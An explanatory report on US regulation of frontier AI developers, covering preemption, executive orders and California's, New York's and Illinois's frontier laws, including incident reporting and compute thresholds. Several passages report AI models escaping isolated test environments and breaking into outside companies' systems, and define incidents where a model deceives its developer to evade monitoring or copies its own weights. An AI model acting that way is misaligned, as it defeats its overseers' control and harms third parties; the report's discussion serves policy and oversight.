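# AI regulation in the United States and the rules for frontier AI developers

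## Who can make rules for AI developers in the United States?

Several bodies make rules for companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) in the United States, but none has written a complete set. As of December 2026, Congress had passed no general AI law. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a survey by the Congressional Research Service, which does research for members of Congress, reports that no federal statute gives the government broad powers over how companies develop or use AI, and that recent Congresses have mostly passed narrower provisions. Other rules come from a few state laws, presidential orders, the older powers of federal agencies, the terms of government contracts, and lawsuits. These differ in whom they bind and how easily they can be undone, and much of the argument over AI policy is about those differences.

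### The legal instruments

A statute is a law that a legislature passes and that the president, or a state's governor, normally signs. It binds everyone it covers, including private companies, until the legislature changes it or a court strikes it down. Congress has difficulty passing statutes. The TAKE IT DOWN Act, which became law in May 2025, is an example of the kind of AI bill that Congress does pass. It makes it a crime to publish AI-generated intimate images of people without their consent, according to the National Law Review. Broader proposals have failed, including those that would have reduced regulation. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) recounts this defeat for the tech industry.

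An executive order is a written instruction from the president, usually to federal agencies. *Executive Orders* (Richards, 2021) explains that an order has legal effect only if it draws on a power that the Constitution gives the president or that Congress has delegated. When someone challenges the president's authority to act, courts apply a three-part test from a 1952 case about the seizure of steel mills. The president's power is greatest where Congress has authorised the action, uncertain where Congress has been silent, and weakest where Congress has decided otherwise. A valid order has the force of law, but a later president can generally revoke it, and Congress can cancel the effect of an order that rests on delegated power.

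An executive order's effect on a private company therefore depends on the statute behind it, if there is one. President Trump's Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (June 2026), told agencies to design a voluntary scheme through which developers can show the government their most cyber-capable models before release. The order expressly states that it does not create a mandatory licence or clearance for new models. Agencies must carry out the order, but developers can decline to take part in the scheme. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the scheme has gaps if major developers do so.

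Agencies can bind companies directly where Congress has given them the power to make rules. Under the Administrative Procedure Act, which governs how agencies act, an agency normally publishes a proposal, takes public comments and explains its final choice. A company that objects can ask a court to set the rule aside. Repealing a rule usually requires the same steps, so rules take longer than executive orders to make and to repeal. Agencies can act faster by issuing interim rules. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department issued one on 16 November to address a loophole through which Chinese AI developers had rented computing power on restricted chips in overseas data centres.

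Some agency documents look like rules but are not binding. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main federal consumer protection agency, voted in July 2026 to seek comment on a proposed policy statement about state AI laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026). A policy statement explains how an agency interprets the law, but courts can interpret it differently. The federal government also sometimes acts against one company without writing a general rule. The Congressional Research Service notes that the administration required Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, to suspend access to a frontier model with advanced cyber capabilities. Such an order binds the company that receives it, but other developers have to guess what standard the government applied.

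The government can also set rules as a customer, by writing conditions into its contracts to buy AI. These conditions bind the company that signs and often its subcontractors. A company can refuse the work, and the two sides can change the terms by agreement, without a vote in Congress and usually without public comment. Grants can carry similar conditions. In 2023 President Biden instructed agencies that fund life-science research to require their grantees to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that followed a federal screening framework. The instruction did not require suppliers to screen their orders, but it gave those that wanted to sell to federally funded laboratories a good reason to do so. According to the National Law Review, obligations in federal contracts often become expectations in the wider market in this way.

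Courts act last, because they can only decide disputes that someone brings to them. A court's judgment binds the parties, and an appeals court's reasoning also binds the courts below it in later cases. A higher court can reverse the judgment. If the case depends on the meaning of a statute, the legislature can rewrite the statute, sometimes before the case is decided. Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024, and both the Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI sued over it. In May 2026 the state replaced the law with a milder one. No court had yet ruled, according to Broadband Breakfast.

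### How federal law displaces state law

Federal law can displace state law because the Constitution's Supremacy Clause makes federal law "the supreme Law of the Land." Lawyers call this displacement preemption. *Federal Preemption* (Adkins, Pepper and Sykes, 2023) divides it into two types. Preemption is express when Congress writes into a statute that states may not regulate some matter. It is implied when the statute has no such words, or none that fit the case, and a court infers the same result from the statute's structure and purpose. A court may infer it because federal regulation fills a whole field and leaves no room for the states, or because the state and federal laws conflict. They conflict if a company cannot obey both or if the state law obstructs what Congress set out to do.

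*Geier v. American Honda* (2000), a car safety case, illustrates most of this. In the 1980s, federal regulators required carmakers to put automatic protection, such as airbags or self-fastening seat belts, in a growing share of new cars, and let them choose the device. Alexis Geier was injured in a 1987 Honda that had no airbag. She sued under local law, arguing that a safe design would have included one. The Supreme Court agreed that the express preemption clause in the federal car-safety statute did not cover a lawsuit like hers. But it still ruled against her, because a local duty to install airbags would obstruct the federal plan for carmakers to gradually introduce a mix of devices.

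Much of the disagreement in *Geier* was about whether the federal standard was a floor or a ceiling. A floor is a national minimum that states may exceed, so a state could have required airbags in every car. A ceiling also blocks stricter state rules. Geier's lawyers read the standard as a minimum. The Court read the carmakers' freedom to choose as part of the policy, so the standard worked as a ceiling even though Congress had not explicitly made it one.

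Congress can add a savings clause to an AI bill to shield certain state laws from preemption, but Adkins and colleagues warn that courts may still find implied preemption beyond the terms of a statute's preemption clause. Judges sometimes start from a presumption that Congress did not mean to displace the states' traditional powers over health and safety, though the Supreme Court has applied that presumption inconsistently. It is still unsettled whether the FRONTIER Act, the leading House bill on frontier AI, would set a floor that states can exceed or a ceiling that they cannot. Its Democratic co-author proposed in November 2026 to let stricter state laws survive.

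The general case for preemption is that a company that sells nationwide follows one set of rules, written by specialists with a national view. Opponents value the chance to try out different policies, and they think citizens have more influence over a state legislature than over Congress. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that both arguments came up at a Washington panel in December 2026. Matt Schruers, who heads a trade association of technology companies, said that inconsistent state requirements fall hardest on smaller businesses. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator from Utah, objected to a proposed three-year block on state rules, calling three years "a lifetime in AI".

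An executive order generally cannot override state law by itself. The Supremacy Clause gives priority to the Constitution, to treaties and to "the Laws of the United States", and an order is an instruction within the executive branch. Bullock (2025), in *Legal Obstacles to Implementation of the AI Executive Order*, writes that Congress can certainly preempt state AI laws, while the president "generally" cannot do so alone. The word "generally" leaves room for cases in which Congress has already delegated the necessary power, so that the statute displaces state law. Federal regulations can override state law for the same reason, and Sehgal (2026), in *AI Executive Order Presentation*, explained this difference between regulations and orders to legislators in Vermont. In Executive Order 14365 of December 2025, President Trump therefore told officials to sue states, look for grants to withhold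 and draft a bill for Congress.

### Why frontier developers get rules of their own

Most American AI law concerns the use of AI. The Brennan Center, a legal policy institute, counted more than 149 significant AI laws in at least 40 states since 2019, on subjects such as healthcare and hiring. A hospital or employer using an AI tool can reasonably be held responsible for what happens to its own patients or applicants, but it has little control over what the underlying model can do. The developer decides how to train the model, which tests to run before release and how well to guard its weights, the numbers that make it work. If a model can help an attacker break into computer networks or build a biological weapon, the harm may fall on people who never dealt with any company that uses it. This is why frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems, are treated as a separate category.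 Most American laws and bills identify them by the amount of computation used in training. The Congressional Research Service compares the federal approach to such models with the treatment of lasers and avionics, which also have both civilian and military uses. Size is an imperfect measure of a model's danger, and this objection helped defeat the first major state bill on frontier models.

### From the Biden order to the first state laws

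On 30 October 2023 President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, the first broad federal attempt to oversee the most powerful AI models. It required their developers to report on training and safety tests. It also set a provisional threshold of 10^26 computing operations, above which officials were to presume that a model could assist in cyberattacks, and directed the Commerce Department to propose identity checks on foreign customers of American cloud computing (Federal Register, 2023). Biden relied for legal authority partly on a statute about economic emergencies and partly on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law for steering industry towards national defence. The Mercatus Center, a free-market research institute, argued that this stretched the 1950 law too far, since earlier presidents had used it for concrete shortages and supply problems.

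President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, the first day of his second term, before a court had to settle that question. It was one of 78 presidential actions he cancelled through the White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025). The order had been the main federal policy on frontier AI for less than fifteen months.

In August 2024 California's legislature passed Senate Bill 1047, which would have required developers of large models to test them for safety before release. The bill aimed to keep models above a certain computing threshold from causing "critical harms", such as cyberattacks or weapons of mass destruction, and would have imposed a form of liability on their developers (Gluck, 2024, *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Vetoes High-Profile AI Bill*). OpenAI and much of Silicon Valley opposed it. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on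 29 September 2024. In his veto message, quoted by The Hill, he argued that focusing on the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous.

Despite his earlier objection to size thresholds, Newsom accepted one in September 2025 when he signed SB 53, a lighter law that Bullock describes as requiring little more than the safety protocols frontier developers already publish. New York enacted its RAISE Act that December, and Illinois followed in July 2026. California's law took effect in January 2026, and The Paypers, a trade publication, reported in *New York RAISE Act* (2026) that the other two would take effect at the start of 2027.

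### The sources of rules in December 2026

| Source | Who issues it | Does it bind developers? | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General federal AI statute | Congress | It would | None; the FRONTIER Act is pending and under revision |
| State frontier laws | State legislatures and governors | Yes, if they meet the laws' thresholds | California's in force; New York's and Illinois's start in 2027 |
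| Executive Order 14409 (model review) | President | No; it binds agencies, and developers may volunteer | In force |
| Executive Order 14365 (state AI laws) | President | No; it binds agencies | In force; state laws stand unless a court or Congress displaces them |
| White House legislative framework | White House | No | Recommendations to Congress since March 2026 |
| Export rules | Commerce Department | Yes, for the exports they cover | In force; interim rule on overseas computing added in November 2026 |
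| FTC policy statement on state AI laws | FTC | No | Proposed in July 2026 |
| Consumer protection and civil rights law | Congress and the states; agencies and courts enforce it | Yes, like other companies | In force |
| Order to a single company | Federal executive branch | Yes, the company it names | Used against Anthropic in 2026 |
| Contract terms | The agency that buys | Yes, those that sign | Differ from contract to contract |
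| Technical standards and test agreements | National Institute of Standards and Technology | Standards do not, unless a contract adopts them; companies choose whether to sign test agreements | In use |
| Court judgments | Federal and state courts | Yes, the parties; appeals rulings also guide later cases | Colorado replaced its AI law before any ruling |

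## What do the California, New York and Illinois laws require?

The three state laws on frontier models work mainly through disclosure. They require the largest developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, to follow that plan, to summarise their safety tests when they release a model, and to tell the state about certain serious incidents. A developer that fails to do so can be fined. None of the laws requires developers to get approval before releasing a model.

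The three laws are California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53; New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, in the version the state adopted in March 2026 to replace its original; and Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, or SB 315. New York and Illinois copied much of California's wording. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, in *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), describes the result as a common regulatory template. A company that has prepared for California's law has probably done most of the preparation needed for the other two. The laws differ mainly in their deadlines, their rules on audits and whistleblowers, and the offices that receive reports.

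These laws impose their most extensive duties on large frontier developers, which have annual revenue above $500 million. They impose no duties on companies that only use AI tools, whereas Connecticut's SB 5 is mainly about such use.

All three laws define catastrophic risk in the same way. It is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do at least one of the following:

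- give expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evade the control of its developer or user

The definition leaves out most of the harms that other AI laws address. If a chatbot gave bad medical advice to thousands of people, the harm would not meet the definition because it would not come from a single incident. A fall in a company's share price does not count as property damage. The definition also excludes lawful federal government activity and information that people could easily find without an AI model.

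### The published framework

A large frontier developer must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a frontier AI framework that covers ten topics listed in the laws. The developer must explain how it decides whether a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk, what protections it applies if they do, and how it reviews those protections before releasing a model or using it extensively inside the company. Other topics include the security of unreleased model weights, the use of outside evaluators, and the risk that a model used internally will get around the company's oversight.

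Each developer chooses the danger thresholds and protections in its safety policy, and no state office has to approve them. But the laws require the developer to follow the policy. Before 2026, a developer could publish a safety policy and later ignore it, with little legal risk beyond a possible claim that it had misled people. Under SB 53, failing to follow the policy is itself a violation.

This gives developers a reason to write vaguely, since a specific promise is easier to break. New York tried to limit vagueness by requiring a developer to describe "in detail" how it handles each topic, while California and Illinois require only a description of how the developer "approaches" it. No court has yet had to decide how much detail is enough, so it is unclear how much difference the wording will make.

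A developer must review its framework at least once a year. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The laws do not forbid changes that weaken the framework, such as dropping a safety commitment, and a change can take effect before the public learns of it.

### Reports on new models

A developer must publish a transparency report before or when it releases a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an old one. Smaller frontier developers need only report the release date, the languages and types of output that the model supports, its intended uses, any restrictions on use, and a way to contact the company. Large developers must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, the role of outside evaluators, and the other steps they took under their framework. Most large developers already publish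 a long technical document with each model, often called a system card, and the laws accept this document if it contains the required information. Illinois also requires the summaries to be machine-readable.

Developers can publish the report on the day they release the model, so officials and outside experts have no guaranteed time to read it before the release. A developer could report that its tests found a serious danger and release the model anyway. This would break the law only if the developer's own framework ruled out the release or if the report was misleading. All three laws prohibit materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith.

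Developers often use their most capable models internally for months before anyone else can. The laws do not treat internal use as a release, so it does not trigger a transparency report. A large developer must still send the state a confidential summary of any assessment it makes of the catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. The developer can choose a different schedule in California if it is reasonable, but in New York the state's office has to agree to it.

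Developers may redact what they publish to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They have to describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as they can without revealing it, and keep the full version for five years.

### Which incidents count

The laws require every frontier developer, large or small, to report a "critical safety incident". The term covers four kinds of event:

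- someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or alters or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm
- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury
- a model deceives its developer in order to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk

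The last of these is the only one that can apply before anyone is harmed. It does not cover deception in a test designed to provoke it. Without this exception, developers would have to report deception that they had deliberately provoked in their own safety research.

California gives developers 15 days from the discovery of an incident to report it. New York allows 72 hours from when the developer determines that an incident has occurred or learns enough to reasonably believe that one has. Illinois also allows 72 hours but uses only the reasonable-belief test. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, all three states require the developer to tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

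### An example: stolen model weights

A large developer whose model is used in all three states does not have to report the theft of the model's weights under any of the three laws if the theft has not resulted in death or injury. This will still be true on 4 January 2027, when all three laws will be in force. The gap is surprising because theft is one of the main dangers that the laws address elsewhere. A thief who has the weights can run the model without the developer's safeguards, and the developer cannot get the weights back.

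A developer might still have to report a theft because of its own framework. The company has to explain in the framework how it secures its unreleased weights and responds to critical safety incidents. If it also promises there to notify the government of any theft, it has to keep that promise. These laws would let a company that made no such promise keep the theft secret, provided that it did not mislead anyone about the risk, though other laws might require disclosure.

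Now suppose that the thieves have already used the model to attack a hospital's computers, that a patient has died as a result, and that the developer learns all of this on the same Monday morning. The theft is now a critical safety incident, and these deadlines apply:

| Deadline | Whom the developer must tell | Under which law |
|---|---|---|
| Tuesday 5 January, 9 a.m. | A suitable authority, such as the police, if there is an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury | All three |
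| Thursday 7 January, 9 a.m. | The AI office in New York's Department of Financial Services | RAISE Act |
| Thursday 7 January, 9 a.m. | Illinois's emergency management agency and its attorney general | SB 315 |
| Tuesday 19 January | California's Office of Emergency Services | SB 53 |

The report must give the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies as a critical safety incident, and "a short and plain statement" of what happened. The states' reporting forms must also cover whether the incident involved internal use of the model. The required contents do not include the cause, the extent of the damage or the company's plans to prevent a repeat. A developer may amend its report as it learns more. The New York office can also write rules to seek further information after an incident.

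The developer might know about the theft for weeks before it connects the theft to a death, and the deadlines would then start later. In New York and Illinois, they would start once the developer had enough facts for a reasonable belief that an incident had occurred, so it could not wait until it finished investigating. California's 15 days run from "discovering" the incident, but SB 53 does not specify how sure the developer must be for that to count as discovery.

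The 24-hour rule also has a gap, because it applies only when a "critical safety incident" poses an imminent danger. If the thieves were about to attack the hospital but had not yet hurt anyone, the theft would not be a critical safety incident, so on a literal reading the 24-hour deadline would not apply. The legislatures probably did not intend this, and a responsible company would call the police anyway.

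The outcome could also be different if a model deceived its developer to copy its own weights to an outside server. The fourth category might then apply, and the developer would have to report the event even if nobody was hurt.

### Whistleblowers

The California and Illinois laws protect employees who report dangers, but only those whose job includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer may not use a contract to stop these employees from reporting to the attorney general, a federal authority or a responsible person inside the company, or punish them for doing so. The employee needs reasonable cause to believe either that the company's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to the public from a catastrophic risk or that the company has broken the frontier law. Other employees have to rely on the states' general whistleblower laws.

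Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for reports. They must send monthly updates to the person who made a report and share reports with their officers and directors every quarter, but not with any officer or director accused in the report.

California and Illinois differ in what employees can do if the company retaliates. In California, employees can sue, ask the court for a quick order to stop the retaliation, and recover legal fees if they win. The employee has to show that the protected report probably contributed to the company's action. The company must then prove, by the higher standard of "clear and convincing evidence", that it would have done the same thing anyway. Illinois's SB 315 does not include these procedures and gives private individuals no right to sue over violations of the act, but the state's general whistleblower law still applies.

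New York's act has no whistleblower section. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that earlier drafts included whistleblower protections and outside audits, but the final act dropped both and lowered the fines.

### Audits

Illinois is the only one of the three states that requires an outside audit. From 1 January 2028, a large frontier developer must hire an independent auditor every year to check whether it has complied with the act's rules on frameworks, transparency reports, internal-use summaries and truthful statements. The auditor checks only compliance, so it could find that a company had followed a weak framework perfectly. The audit does not cover the rules on incident reports, which are in a different part of the act. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* describes these as safety audits of frontier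 models, but Latham & Watkins, another law firm, calls them compliance audits, which is closer to the text.

Even so, the audit addresses a weakness of the other two laws, under which outsiders usually cannot see whether a developer has carried out the tests and safeguards it promised in its framework. The Illinois auditor gets access to unredacted documents and must assess the company's internal controls, including whether the people responsible for safety have real authority. The company may impose security measures, such as requiring the auditor to read documents on its premises. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy.

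The company chooses and pays its auditor, but SB 315 prohibits either from having a financial interest in the other and prohibits payment that depends on the result. It requires auditors to be competent but does not set up a licensing system. The New York State Senate's bill *S. 10373* (2026), which Senator Gounardes introduced in May, would go further. It would require yearly verification by an outside firm and, from 2029, allow only state-accredited firms. The verifier would also check whether a developer's redactions were justified and whether its public statements matched the verifier's findings.

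### Enforcement and penalties

In each state, one office receives the reports, and only the attorney general can sue for the main penalties. California's reports go to the Office of Emergency Services. New York set up an office within its Department of Financial Services and gave it broad power to write rules. Illinois uses its emergency management agency, together with the attorney general. A member of the public who believes a developer has broken its framework can complain but cannot sue the company under these laws.

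New York and Illinois also require large developers to file a disclosure statement and pay a share of the cost of running the system. The statement names the company's main owners and contacts. Without a current statement, a large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state. The requirement resembles a licence, except that neither act lets officials reject a statement because a model is dangerous. The penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day, plus any unpaid fees.

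The main penalties are higher. California can seek up to $1 million per violation, depending on its severity. New York and Illinois can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. A $1 million fine is 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company that counts as large, with $500 million in revenue, and a far smaller share for the leading developers. A single fine is therefore unlikely to change a decision about a major release. Several violations could cost more, and a public finding that a company broke its own safety rules might hurt it more than the fine. The penalty clauses apply only to large developers, so they set no fine for smaller frontier developers that fail to report incidents as required.

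Under all three laws, the state can let developers follow a future federal rule on incident reports instead of its own, if the federal rule is at least as strict. In Illinois, following the federal rule can excuse a developer from the whole act, but only if that rule also requires comparable outside audits.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force from | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audits from 1 January 2028 |
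| Published framework | Yes | Yes, "in detail" | Yes |
| Report with each new model | Yes | Yes | Yes, with machine-readable summaries |
| Incident report | 15 days from discovery | 72 hours from determination or reasonable belief | 72 hours from reasonable belief |
| If there is imminent danger | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes, with special court procedures | None in the act | Yes, without those procedures |
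| Outside audit | Not required | Not required | Every year |
| Disclosure statement | Not required | Every two years | Every year |
| Office that receives reports | Office of Emergency Services | Office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and attorney general |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
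| State approval before release | Not required | Not required | Not required |

### Compliance since January 2026

Only California's law has been in force long enough to produce any evidence, and much of that evidence is secret. CalMatters (2025) reported before the law took effect that the public cannot obtain incident reports through records requests. The state can share the reports, possibly redacted, with legislators and the governor. The Office of Emergency Services must publish anonymised totals each year, and California Agency Reports' *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code* lists the first as due on 1 January 2027. New York's first summary is due a year later and Illinois's a year after that.

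How California handles this first period may matter elsewhere, since two states have already copied its law. In *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Ziosi et al. (2026) argue that how the state implements SB 53 will affect AI governance across the United States and abroad.

The first prominent allegation of a violation came in February 2026, when the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking its own framework by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex. The model had reached the framework's "high" level of cybersecurity risk. The framework requires safeguards at that level to stop models from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding their abilities (Fortune, 2026). The Midas Project argued that OpenAI did not appear to have put those safeguards in place before the release.

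OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework. It said the extra safeguards are necessary only if a model combines high cybersecurity risk with long-range autonomy, roughly the ability to work for a long time without human direction. The company admitted the wording was "ambiguous" and said it had tried to clarify it in the safety report that accompanied the model. The Midas Project answered that OpenAI should have cleared up any ambiguity before releasing the model. Its founder, Tyler Johnston, told Fortune the potential violation was "especially embarrassing given how low the floor SB 53 sets is".

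The dispute depends on how to read a rule that OpenAI wrote for itself. If the Midas Project read it correctly, OpenAI may have violated SB 53 even if the model never harmed anyone, because the law requires a developer to comply with its own framework. The law's good-faith exception would not clearly protect OpenAI, since it covers misleading statements and not failures to comply. If OpenAI's reading is right, it did not violate the law. If the safety report changed the rule instead of explaining it, OpenAI may have had to publish a revised framework and justify the change. The attorney general's office told Fortune that it was "committed to enforcing the laws of our state".

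In a more serious incident in July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing escaped an environment that was supposed to be isolated, connected to the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Pho (2026) reported in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that SB 53 did not apply to the attack. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the law, considers this a mistake.

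The definitions help explain the result. A loss of control counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury, and a cyberattack counts as a catastrophe only if it does enormous damage. The category for deceptive models comes closest to fitting, but the state would have to show that the models deceived OpenAI to get around its controls, that the test was not designed to provoke such behaviour, and that the episode revealed a materially increased catastrophic risk. When Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI over the attack in November, he relied on public nuisance and unfair competition law, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*.

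In August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had previously opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* describes two proposals. Developers would have to monitor models during training and testing for conduct that could breach another company's security and expose its confidential information. They would also need stronger protections throughout development to keep models from getting around internal security controls. Both proposals cover the period before release, when SB 53 relies mostly on what the developer has promised in its framework. Engadget notes that Anthropic also disclosed in July that its Claude models had left their test environments and entered the systems of three outside organisations.

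In September, the legislators behind the three laws, Wiener, Alex Bores of New York and Daniel Didech of Illinois, asked the leading developers to negotiate a joint safety agreement, with independent checks on whether each company kept to it. KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026) reports that they proposed the agreement because they expected AI to advance faster than governments could act, but did not see it as a replacement for legislation.

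## Which companies and models do the rules cover?

The rules for frontier AI apply to a small group of developers, and lawmakers have used three measures to identify them: training compute (the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model), company size (in revenue or spending), and capability (how well the finished model does on a test). The state laws and the FRONTIER Act combine compute with company size, while Executive Order 14409 relies on a capability test.

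Developers can calculate compute before training starts, so they know in advance whether a law will apply. More compute has also usually meant a more capable model. Company size is easy to check from accounts, and a size test spares start-ups and universities much of the cost of compliance. A capability test measures the danger more directly. It can identify a small model that is unusually good at hacking, and Governor Newsom raised the problem of small but dangerous models when he vetoed SB 1047. But nobody can test a model until the developer has trained it, and the result depends on which test officials choose and how hard the testers try to bring out its abilities.

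### The tests in each law

All three state laws define a frontier model as a foundation model that took more than 10^26 operations to train, the same threshold as in President Biden's 2023 order. A foundation model is trained on broad data, designed for general output and adaptable to many tasks. A system that only forecasts the weather is therefore outside the laws, however much compute it took to train.

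In California and New York, a company becomes a frontier developer when it starts a training run that it intends to take past 10^26 operations. It counts as large if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year. All revenue counts, so an AI laboratory owned by a big retailer would be large even if the laboratory itself had never sold anything. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026), the two states' laws have the same scope except that New York's requires a link to the state and exempts academic research at its universities.

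The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), in its July text, keeps the 10^26 threshold but measures companies differently, using their total revenue and AI development spending over the previous 36 months. A large frontier developer had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion, an average of about $333 million a year. A very large one had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion, and it would also face reviews by licensed outside bodies. The spending totals include security and evaluation as well as training.

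These tests can classify the same company differently. A developer that earns $100 million a year and has spent $1.5 billion on AI in three years would be large under the FRONTIER Act but not under the state laws. One that earns $600 million a year and has spent $900 million on AI in three years would be large only under the state laws. A start-up that has raised billions from investors but has no revenue would not be large under either, because the FRONTIER Act requires revenue as well as spending.

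New York originally used a spending test. The New York State Senate's *S. 6953-B* covered developers that had spent more than $100 million on compute to train frontier models, including any start-up that had spent that much but had no revenue. The Future of Privacy Forum's *TFAIA RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2025) noted that California's revenue test could cover a different group of companies. New York switched to California's test in its 2026 amendment.

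Under Executive Order 14409, a model is a "covered frontier model" if the National Security Agency decides that its cyber capabilities are above a classified threshold, regardless of the company's size or the compute used to train the model. Developers cannot determine for themselves whether their models are covered.

| | State laws | FRONTIER Act (July 2026 text) | Executive Order 14409 |
|---|---|---|---|
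| Model test | More than 10^26 operations | More than 10^26 operations | Cyber capability above a classified threshold |
| Company test for the main duties | Revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year | Large: revenue above $50 million and AI spending of at least $1 billion in 36 months | None |
| Higher tier | None | Very large: revenue above $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion in 36 months | None |
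| When a developer can know that the model test applies | Before training | Before training | After the government has tested the model |

### What counts toward 10^26 operations

The total includes the original training run and "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications". Fine-tuning is further training on a narrower set of examples. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks and the developer's software rewards successful attempts. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) warns that this later training could push a model over the threshold even if the original run did not.

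A common rule of thumb gives the compute for the original run:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers in the model, and tokens are the pieces of text that it learns from, typically a little shorter than a word. For each token, the model uses each parameter in roughly one multiplication and one addition, which makes two operations. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. For a model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens, the sum is:

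6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25

The model's training compute is 36% of the threshold, so it is not a frontier model. To reach 10^26 operations with the same number of parameters, the developer would need to train it on about 42 trillion tokens.

The model could also cross the threshold through later training. If the developer improves it with several rounds of reinforcement learning, each taking 2 × 10^25 operations, the total after three rounds is 9.6 × 10^25, still just below the threshold. A fourth round brings the total to 1.16 × 10^26, and the new version is a frontier model even though no single run came close to the threshold.

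Many recent models use only some of their parameters for each token, and only those count in the formula. A model with a trillion parameters that uses 50 billion of them for each token, and is trained on 30 trillion tokens, needs about 9 × 10^24 operations, which is less than a tenth of the threshold.

The laws are less clear about compute that contributes to a model indirectly. In knowledge distillation, a developer uses the output of a large model to train a smaller one that can do much of the same work. New York's original act covered models distilled from frontier models, but the 2026 amendment removed this part, as Cooley explains. California's law does not mention distillation either. If only the small model's own training counts, a developer could use most of the compute to train a large model that it never releases, then sell a distilled model that is below the compute threshold.

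To count as a frontier developer in California or New York, a company must itself have used, or intend to use, enough compute to meet the threshold. A start-up that lightly fine-tunes someone else's frontier model is therefore probably not covered, though Cooley advises companies that modify frontier models to check whether they are.

### Capable models below the line

Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. Some of these set new performance records, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). Kaplan explains that training methods have improved quickly, so developers get more capability from each operation, and compute alone is no longer a good enough guide to what a model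 can do.

机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an article in the Chinese technology press, reports that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said people often overestimate the compute behind the company's models, and that many of the 2026 models were far below 10^26. The article's figures are for a single training run, so a few models might still exceed the legal threshold once later rounds of training are counted.

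In early 2025, Anthropic told the business professor Ethan Mollick that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was below the threshold of 10^26 operations but that future models would be much bigger, according to a note by Mollick that the programmer Simon Willison (2025) quoted. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* cites estimates by the research group Epoch AI that OpenAI's GPT-5 needed less compute for its original training run than its predecessor did. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* cites a projection that about 30 models will exceed the threshold by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030, compared with a handful today. Even if that projection is right, some of the most capable models could fall below the threshold.

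The state laws may still cover Anthropic despite Kaplan's disclosure. California and New York define a frontier developer as a company that "has trained" a frontier model. One such model is enough, even if it is old or the company never released it, and neither law has a clause that ends this status when the company's newer models are smaller. Kaplan's figure covers most of the released models, but not all, so another could be larger. The figure also excludes unreleased models, and Anthropic's charts show three of these, from August, September and November 2026.

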